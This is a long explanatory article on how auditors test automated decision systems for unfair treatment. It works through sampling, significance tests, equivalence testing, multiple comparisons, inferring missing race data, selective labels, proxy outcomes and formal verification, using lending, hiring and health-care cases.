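A single numerical threshold would be hard to justify for every high-risk use, because a low selection rate hurts a group when the system grants loans but helps it when the system picks people to investigate. European judges also decide case by case how large a disparity is too large, so a system that met a numerical threshold could still discriminate unlawfully.

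A standard could instead require each developer to choose a measure and a limit before testing, and to explain the choice. An auditor could then check whether the system meets that limit. But developers would have an incentive to choose limits they could easily meet, and outsiders might never see the results. Developers can assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring and lending. The act does not require them to publish their test reports, whereas New York employers must publish their audits.

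## How can a sample of decisions show whether a criterion is met?

If a developer names a measure and a limit before testing, an auditor can check the system against them. Suppose the invented lender had promised to keep its two groups' approval rates within 5 percentage points of each other, then approved 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B. The 12-point gap exceeds the limit, but if the rates came from only 50 applicants in each group, chance could easily have produced it, and the next 50 in each group might show no gap.

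An audit that allows for chance has six steps:

1. Choose the fairness criterion and a tolerance, which is the largest gap that counts as acceptable.
2. Define the unit of analysis, which is the set of decisions to compare, such as those for one job opening or everything a vendor has scored.
3. Draw a sample of those decisions.
4. Estimate the gap from the sample.
5. State how uncertain the estimate is.
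6. Give a verdict.

The auditor should settle the first two steps before seeing any results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that auditors report every measure they tried.

The sample should be random. A sample of complaints, for example, would come mostly from people who had a bad result. If Group B makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 people will include only about 50 of them, so the auditor may do better to draw 500 people at random from each group. If the lender can supply every decision it has made, the auditor can calculate the gap in past decisions exactly, but must still allow for chance when estimating how the same system will treat future applicants.

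### Could chance explain the gap?

The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same true selection rate. Let s_A and s_B be the selection rates in the sample, n_A and n_B the numbers of people, and p the selection rate of both groups together. Then:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a gap due to chance. With 500 people per group, p is 0.44 and the typical chance gap is 3.1 points. The lender's gap of 12 points is about 3.8 times as large, so z is about 3.8. With 50 people per group, the typical chance gap is 9.9 points and z is about 1.2, even though the impact ratio is 0.76 in both cases.

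Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The p-value, the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance, is about 1 in 7,500 for the larger sample and 23% for the smaller one.

The test assumes that the decisions are independent. If the same applicant appears in the data many times, or one recruiter rejects a whole batch for the same reason, the real uncertainty is greater than the calculated uncertainty.

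### How large could the gap be?

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap. The usual 95% interval is:

(s_A − s_B) ± 1.96 × √[s_A × (1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B × (1 − s_B)/n_B]

If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. For the lender, the interval runs from 6 to 18 points with 500 people per group, and from −7 to 31 points with 50. With the larger sample, a similar calculation puts the impact ratio between 0.66 and 0.88. The lender's approval rates almost certainly differ between the groups, but even 1,000 decisions aren't enough to establish that the true ratio is below 0.8.

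Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how many people the audit needs. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap significant, the number per group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [s_A × (1 − s_A) + s_B × (1 − s_B)] / gap²

Detecting a gap between 50% and 38% takes about 265 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 50% and 44%, takes about 1,080, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. In the earlier lender example, where 10% of good borrowers in one group and 20% in the other were wrongly refused, an auditor would need about 200 good borrowers from each group to detect the difference, ten times as many as the reviewer read. If only 30% of a group would repay, the auditor would have to sample about 650 applicants from that group to find 200 good borrowers.

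A larger sample does not correct a wrong comparison. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) reports simulated audits of decisions in different cities. The system was fair by design in these cities, but legitimate reasons for different rates were concentrated in certain places. When the audit ignored those reasons, it flagged 11% of the cities with 400 decisions, 16% with 800 and 21% with 1,600. When it accounted for them correctly, it flagged about 5% at every sample size.

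### Pass, fail or insufficient information

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a system is fair. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) nevertheless issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval includes zero. Under that rule, the lender would get a certificate with 50 applicants per group but lose it with 500, so a company could improve its chances of getting one by supplying less data.

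Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, put the burden on the company instead. They borrow equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two versions of a medicine work almost identically. The company passes only if the data rule out gaps larger than the tolerance in either direction. In the standard version, this means that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Their audit has three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. Here is how a simple version would judge the invented lender, along with a larger lender whose approval rates are 45% and 44%:

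| Lender and sample | 90% interval for the gap | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lender, 50 per group | −4 to 28 points | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| Invented lender, 500 per group | 7 to 17 points | Fail | Insufficient information |
| Larger lender, 5,000 per group | −1 to 3 points | Pass | Pass |

Even a lender with no gap between groups would need data on about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. That is a lot of data for a small company, but much less would probably not be enough for anyone to vouch for the company's fairness.

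The uncertainty formula also has to suit the data. Huang and Hooker examined premiums quoted by 34 auto insurers in Illinois for signs that a pricing factor was standing in for race. Their test fits two statistical models to the same prices, one with race and one without, and checks how much the factor's estimated effect changes. The standard formula treats the two models as independent, which exaggerates the uncertainty, and it flagged no insurer. With a corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16. (The data covered zip codes rather than individual customers, so the researchers present this as an illustration and not as a verdict on any insurer.)

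*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the researchers behind the certificate of fairness, also uses a tolerance. It distinguishes formally declaring a violation, where a false accusation is a serious error, from early screening, where missing a problem is worse. In one simulation, all 26 groups were exactly at the tolerance, so none was in violation. The more sensitive of the paper's two screening methods wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the formal method. When all 26 groups were modestly over the tolerance, the same screening method caught 46% of them and the formal method caught 12%. A regulator could use the screening method to decide where to investigate and the formal method before imposing a penalty.

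They also tested whether COMPAS has higher precision for Black defendants than for white defendants. They found with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.5 points, which is enough to show a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point one. However, they treated the precision for white defendants as exactly known, although it is an estimate based on 854 people. Allowing for that uncertainty, using ProPublica's counts, lowers the minimum gap to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence, which still shows a violation of the 1-point tolerance, and to 0.6 points at 95% confidence, which does not.

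An auditor who has to submit test cases one at a time may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeating the ordinary z-test five times as data come in raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that stops once the evidence for compliance or violation passes a set limit. They do not claim that their limits guarantee an exact error rate. When a system's gap was close to the tolerance, their audits often used all the available cases without reaching a verdict.

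### Small groups and many comparisons

The z-test is unreliable when counts are small. Ferrara and colleagues use a similar large-sample test only if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 refused, both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a wide range of possible rates and narrows it as counts are added.

No method can produce a finding from too few people. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of all applicants. The smallest group for which Ferrara and colleagues could call the result significant has 35 members, and all 35 would have to be refused. That would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and more often in a smaller group. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls group sizes below this minimum a "no-power zone". A group in this zone should get a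 verdict of insufficient information. With very large groups, the method flags even small gaps, because it tests for a gap of exactly zero. At this lender, a 1-point gap would be significant with about 19,000 people per group, so an auditor still needs to set a tolerance.

Checking many groups or jobs creates another problem. If an auditor tests 100 jobs in which there is no real gap, about five will look significant by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, and works as follows:

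1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flag that result and every one before it.

Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three jobs. Without a correction the auditor would flag four, and with Bonferroni only one.

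### What 300 files can show

Sampling also makes human review manageable. Reading 300 files at five minutes each takes 25 hours, compared with 200 hours to read every application for an average pymetrics position.

If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all decisions are faulty. If the fault rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a system that makes 100,000 decisions, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 faults. If the reviewers found six faults instead, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

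This calculation works only if reviewers recognize faults. If they notice half of them, the 1% limit becomes 2%. An auditor can measure what share they notice by mixing in files with known errors. Hiding the system's decision until reviewers have made their own would also make sense, because recommendations strongly swayed participants in the résumé experiment. Small groups are still a problem, since a group with 30 of the 300 files has a limit of about 10%.

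Random review is an inefficient way to find the people a system has harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) instead ranks decisions by how much the score changes when an applicant's protected characteristics, and facts closely tied to them, are switched to those of the favored group. The test used census records in place of job applications. Reviewing the top 5% of the ranking would have found 55% of the people whom the switch moved from rejection to acceptance, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership. The ranking did well partly because the same calculation produces it and defines who was harmed. An auditor also needs a random sample to estimate how many people were harmed, because the fault rate in a ranked list is not the overall fault rate.

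### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The choice of unit can matter as much as the statistics. Imagine a vendor that screens applicants for two positions:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst** | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| **Warehouse worker** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 |
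| **Both together** | 220 of 400 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

An auditor who pools the two positions finds a ratio well above 0.8. For the analyst job alone, however, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67, and z is 4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the disparity. The warehouse job's results offset this disparity in the totals, but they don't help Black applicants who want to be analysts.

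Pooling decisions across jobs can hide a gap even when the same group is accepted at a lower rate for each job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for a warehouse job, and 40% and 30% for an analyst job. The Black acceptance rate is 0.75 times the white rate for both jobs. If three quarters of the Black applicants apply for the warehouse job and three quarters of the white applicants apply for the analyst job, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 52.5% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants.

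Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in the pymetrics records, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions combined, every racial group they studied had an impact ratio of at least 0.90 and so passed the four-fifths rule. The researchers argued that US guidelines apply to each job, so they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

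| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, and 31% of all Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, about 29,300, because far more of them applied.

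The correction removed 54 of the 136 positions initially flagged for Black applicants, leaving 82. The corrected figure is safer for a claim about the vendor as a whole. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate particular employers.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Black applicants for computing and mathematical jobs had a combined ratio of 0.81, although 17% of the tested positions in that category had adverse impact on them. When applicants were grouped by both race and gender, about 44% of the applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because it comes from comparing selection rates with the highest rate among eight groups instead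 of four, which makes a low ratio more likely.

About 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers expect they underestimated the total adverse impact, since they could not count these people or test positions where too few had answered. They very likely did undercount the people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

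These results matter for New York City's audits because the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of a vendor's positions. An audit done that way could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants while dozens of individual positions fall below 0.8. When each position is tested separately, some have too few applicants to show whether the criterion is met. An auditor can limit this problem by reporting the pooled figure alongside the separate ones.

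### The same people, rejected again

An audit can also follow each applicant across positions. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if each application had that chance of rejection independently, the figure would be about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independence would predict, at every number of applications.

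One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model. The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied more widely to related jobs would still have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

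The study is strong evidence that repeated rejection happens, but weaker evidence that sharing a vendor makes it more common than human screening would. For comparison, the researchers used a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection there was close to the rate expected if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak candidates would often be rejected everywhere even if separate human recruiters judged them, and the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of ability.

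### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists in Barcelona

A single selection rate at the end of a process can hide gaps at earlier stages. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit, by the firm Eticas, of hiring through Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's request into search terms, and the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles. The analyst then makes a shortlist, from which the employer hires. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

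Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not significant. (These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93 for women. As with the lender's small sample, the lack of significance does not establish that hiring was equal.) The shortlists looked different:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
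| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were less likely than men to reach the shortlist for full-time and better-paid jobs. The vacancies matched to women in the search results also had minimum pay that was €1,147 a year lower on average than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit of overall hiring by gender would have missed these differences.

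The three gaps in the table that disadvantage women have p-values below 0.001, so the number of comparisons is unlikely to explain them. The p-values probably understate the uncertainty, though, because one candidate can appear in many pairings. The audit cannot establish who or what caused the gaps. The data lack candidates' qualifications and experience, TalentClue did not disclose how it matches people, and nobody recorded the analysts' search terms. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age but kept no record of whether they did.

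People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the data contain none of them. They may never have registered, someone may have screened them out, or the agency may have removed their records. An impact ratio cannot detect this absence because it compares only people in the data. Galdón-Clavell noticed the absence by comparing the candidates with the city's labor force survey.

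Gender is also missing from 24% of the records. Women's ratio for mid-salary jobs is 0.79, which is so close to 0.8 that with the missing entries filled in, it could be above or below 0.8.

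## What can be checked when group membership or true outcomes are unknown?

Gender was missing from many of the Barcelona records, and race from many of the pymetrics ones. Auditors of US credit cards and car loans often have even less data, because the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. The rule has exceptions, such as mortgage lenders, who have to ask. Certain lenders to small businesses will also have to ask from 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

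*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that health insurers lack data on race because collecting it is expensive and many people don't want to state their race for fear of discrimination. Disability data are scarce too. US employers generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer, and EU law gives health data special protection. The European Disability Forum (2026) warns that biased AI can harm people with disabilities, but a company that doesn't know who has a disability cannot compare their results with other people's.

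### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Auditors can estimate an applicant's race when it is unknown. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to Group A and 40% to Group B. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in every 1,000 members of Group A and 3 in every 1,000 members of Group B. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Group A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Group B, so the applicant has a 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2) = 67% chance of belonging to Group B. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

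Many auditors then label the applicant as a member of the likelier group, and some of these labels will be wrong. Suppose that the method mislabels 20% of each group at the invented lender, at random. The true selection rates are 50% and 38%, and the groups are equal in size, so the auditor would measure:

Group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 47.6%

Group B: 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

The true impact ratio is 0.76, but the measured ratio is 0.404 / 0.476 = 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule. Random errors mix the two groups, which shrinks the measured gap from 12 points to 7.2. An auditor who knew the error rate was 20% could recover the true gap by dividing 7.2 by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. This correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

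They often do, because an address says something about income as well as race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show the effect with two imaginary neighborhoods. The high-income one has 70 members of Group A and 30 of Group B, and the low-income one has 30 and 70. An auditor who labels people by neighborhood counts everyone in the first as Group A and everyone in the second as Group B. The first two lenders in this table come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is a further invented case:

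| Lender | Approval rates, high-income neighborhood | Approval rates, low-income neighborhood | True gap (A minus B) | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by income alone | A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favors Group B among neighbors | A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favors Group A among neighbors, and the low-income neighborhood | A 60%, B 20% | A 80%, B 40% | 32 points | −4 points | −2 points |

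The first lender approves 30 members of Group B, but the auditor counts them as members of Group A because they all live in the high-income neighborhood. For the third lender, labeling people by neighborhood reverses the direction of the gap.

The last column shows an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose. The auditor counts someone with a 70% chance of belonging to Group A as 0.7 of a person in Group A and 0.3 of a person in Group B, instead of assigning each person to one group. This gives the right answer if the lender treats neighbors from both groups alike. An auditor of an automated system could ensure that an equivalent condition holds by predicting people's groups from every fact the system uses, but census data rarely cover all those facts.

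Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. They predicted race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant a single race exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated them. Labeling only applicants whose predicted race was at least 90% likely exaggerated the gaps further and excluded 63% of applicants.

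The CFPB used BISG in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Critics argued that BISG had overstated the disparity.

### A range instead of a single figure

Kallus and colleagues prove that an auditor with imperfect guesses about applicants' race generally cannot determine the true gap in loan approval rates between racial groups, even with unlimited data. A lender's records link approvals to surnames and addresses, and the census links surnames and addresses to race, but neither source links approvals directly to race. The auditor can still calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit both sources.

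For the invented lender, with 20% of each group mislabeled, the calculation has three steps:

1. Of the 500 people labeled A, 400 belong to Group A and 238 got loans. Only 100 of the 500 belong to Group B, so at least 138 of the loans went to Group A, and perhaps all 238.
2. Of the 500 people labeled B, 100 belong to Group A and 202 got loans. Anywhere from none to 100 of these loans went to Group A.
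3. Group A therefore got between 138 and 338 of the 440 loans, and Group B got the rest.

Group A's true selection rate could be as low as 27.6%, with Group B's at 60.4%, or as high as 67.6%, with Group B's at 20.4%. The gap is therefore between −32.8 and +47.2 points, so the auditor can't tell which group the lender approves more often. The earlier correction to 12 points depended entirely on the assumption that the errors were random. If the method mislabeled only 5% of each group, the range would be about 1 to 21 points, and the auditor could conclude that the lender approves Group A more often, though possibly by only about 1 point.

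Ranges computed from real data can be just as wide. Kallus and colleagues took 14,903 mortgage applications, hid the applicants' race, and inferred it from county, income or both. The resulting ranges contained both the true gap and zero. Their results were clearer for 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, because genetic data revealed much more about both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the data clearly showed that a dosing algorithm identified a smaller share of Asian patients than of others.

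A wide range is frustrating for a regulator, but it is less misleading than a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can test. It also gives the regulator a reason to ask for better data.

### When companies may collect the data

US lenders have one way to ask about race on ordinary loans, a self-test of their compliance with the law. They must tell applicants why they are asking and that answering is optional. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results are privileged only if the lender takes corrective action. The privilege limits use of the results against the lender. According to the Federal Reserve (1997), a privileged self-test must also produce information that the lender could not get from its existing files. A lender that only applies BISG to the surnames and addresses in its loan records would probably not qualify for the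 privilege.

Lenders have also had less reason to run a self-test since the CFPB removed the effects test in July. A federal lawsuit seeks to overturn that change, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

In the EU, the GDPR generally forbids companies to process data on race, ethnic origin or health without a specific legal ground. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the act in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The exception already applies, although developers' duty to look for bias in high-risk systems such as hiring software does not begin until December 2027.

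A company that relies on Article 4a must:

1. establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough;
2. limit reuse of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes;
3. give access only to authorized people, and document that access;
4. keep the data from other parties;
5. delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
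6. record why it needed sensitive data.

The National Law Review reports that European data protection bodies asked in January that companies use such data only where strictly necessary. The final text includes that requirement. The safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they could also obstruct audits. The ban on sharing seems to stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might have to send the company a test to run instead. Deleting the data makes it harder for an investigator to repeat the test later. Article 4a also doesn't require the newly covered companies to test, so a company that would rather not know about a disparity can choose not to collect the data.

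### The outcomes of refused applicants

Even with complete data on race, a lender would not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. The invented lender approved 200 good borrowers in Group A and refused 250 people. Its true positive rate was 100% if none of those 250 would have repaid, and 44% (200 / 450) if all of them would have. In Group B, where it approved 120 good borrowers and refused 310 people, the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. The actual rate is 80% in both groups, but the lender's records are compatible with a large gap in either direction.

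The selective labels problem arises when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. It affects bail decisions, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes. In policing, records show whether people carried contraband only if officers searched them, as *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) describes.

If a loan officer met the applicants and approved those who seemed reliable, we can't assume that refused applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), researchers can calculate an exact figure if they assume that such hidden information played no role and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. A fully automated lender meets the first assumption, since its software uses only the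 recorded facts. But if it refuses everyone below a fixed score, it violates the second and has no repayment data for applicants below that score. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise conclude that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is hidden.

### Learning from lenient decision-makers

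Comparing decision-makers can provide some of the missing information. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a lenient loan officer and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 600 repay. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 420 repay.

The strict officer's records alone are consistent with a true positive rate anywhere from 46% to 100%. But random assignment means both officers saw about the same number of good borrowers. The lenient officer approved 600 good borrowers and refused 200 people who might or might not have repaid, so each officer saw between 600 and 800 good borrowers. The strict officer's true positive rate was therefore between 420 / 800 = 53% and 420 / 600 = 70%. An auditor with enough data could repeat this calculation for each group and compare the ranges.

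Researchers have used this approach mainly with judges, who often get cases roughly at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces it to studies of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). It fails if the lenient officer gets easier cases, or offers better terms that make repayment more likely. It also cannot be used once a company replaces all its officers with one model and one threshold, unless old records still describe the current applicants well.

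Another approach is to record a case's unknown outcome as negative if several experts would consistently reject it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations of a child welfare hotline, where outcomes are known only for reports that workers decide to investigate. Using experts' consistent judgments gave the best predictions, except in the method's known failure case. This may help a developer train a model, but it is risky in a fairness audit because experts who share a prejudice also agree, and the method would then record their unfair rejections as correct.

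### Approving some people at random

The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of the people the system would refuse and see whether they repay. Suppose the invented lender gives loans to 50 such people in each group, and about 10 in Group A and 5 in Group B repay. Allowing for chance, the auditor can now estimate that the true positive rate is between about 71% and 88% in Group A, and between 64% and 90% in Group B. These ranges are far narrower than the earlier ones of 44% to 100% and 28% to 100%, and they don't depend on any assumption about hidden information.

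The lender pays for this with about 85 defaults, which also damage the borrowers' credit records. Even then, the auditor could not confirm that the two rates are within 5 points of each other. A lender could reduce the cost by randomizing only among applicants just below its threshold, but that would reveal nothing about people with much lower scores. (The similarity rule from Dwork and colleagues would produce some of this data anyway, since it requires some randomness in close cases.)

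The acceptable amount of randomness depends on the decision. A benefits agency could check a random sample of the claims its fraud system did not flag, with a modest burden on each claimant. But few people would accept a court that released high-risk defendants at random. Where random selection is unacceptable, an auditor may have to settle for a range of possible values, or for criteria that do not need true outcomes.

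### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

An auditor who knows everyone's race and recorded outcome can still miss serious unfairness if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. The established example is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) of a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care, a benefit. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

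The algorithm used health costs to measure illness. It predicted those costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

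Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. If selection had matched the patients' actual health, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated, the figure would have been 46.5%. (*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these numbers.)

Common fairness checks would have missed this bias. The algorithm selected Black patients, who made up about 12% of the total, roughly one and a half times as often as white patients, so an auditor who compared selection rates might have suspected a bias in their favor. A check of whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found no problem. The bias against Black patients appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a more direct measure of illness, the number of chronic conditions each patient had.

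The 46.5% figure describes one algorithm at one hospital, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers warned against assuming the same results elsewhere. They later developed a version that was fairer and more accurate. The mechanism applies more widely, since any group with less access to a service will tend to have smaller bills.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this problem label bias and tells evaluators to ask whether the predicted outcome is a good proxy for patients' needs. To answer that, they need a second, better measure. The hospital had one because it recorded diagnoses as well as bills. An employer whose model scores applicants on how closely they resemble current staff would have to create one, perhaps by asking supervisors who haven't seen the scores to rate new employees' work. The ratings could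 reflect the supervisors' biases, and they would cover only the people the employer hired.

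## Can fairness be proved instead of estimated?

An auditor who has the model itself doesn't have to rely on a sample of its decisions. A model is a formula, so a computer can sometimes prove a fact about every result the model could produce, much as algebra can prove a fact about every number. "Provably fair" can refer to three guarantees, and a company can have any one without the others.

| What the proof is about | Example | What it leaves open |
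|---|---|---|
| The model's logic | No two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions. | How often each group gets loans |
| The model's behavior on a population | The impact ratio for women is at least 0.8. | Whether real applicants resemble that population |
| The model's identity | The model that the lender registered in January refused this loan. | Whether that model is fair |

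### Searching for two people the model treats differently

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated condition for every permitted input. The usual fairness condition is that two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic must get the same decision. Unlike a paired test, which tries only some of these pairs, a verifier has to cover all of them.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, to a bonus for time in their current job, and approves anyone with a total of at least 60. The bonus is the number of months in the job, minus 12 for members of Group B, but never less than zero. The verifier makes two copies of this model. It gives both copies the same income and months but a different group, and asks a program called a solver to find values that lead to different decisions. The solver has two cases to consider:

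1. With more than 12 months in the job, a member of Group B always scores 12 less than a member of Group A. An income of $40,000 and 24 months give totals of 64 and 52, so the lender approves only the member of Group A.
2. With 12 months or less, the bonus for Group B is zero. An income of $55,000 and 10 months give totals of 65 and 55, which is another violation.

If the verifier checks only incomes of at least $60,000, neither case contains a violation, which proves that the model treats the two groups alike in that range.

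A neural network combines many units, called neurons, that work like this bonus. In the simplest common design, each neuron adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 100 neurons could produce about 10³⁰ cases.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) makes the search for fairness violations more manageable by dividing the possible applicants into small ranges and removing neurons that always output zero within a range. Biswas and Rajan tested it on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predicted people's income, their credit risk or whether they would open a bank deposit. An ordinary solver reached a result for only one network within a 30-hour limit. Fairify reached a result for 19, within 30 minutes each, but all 19 had violations, and it did not prove any network fair for every permitted applicant.

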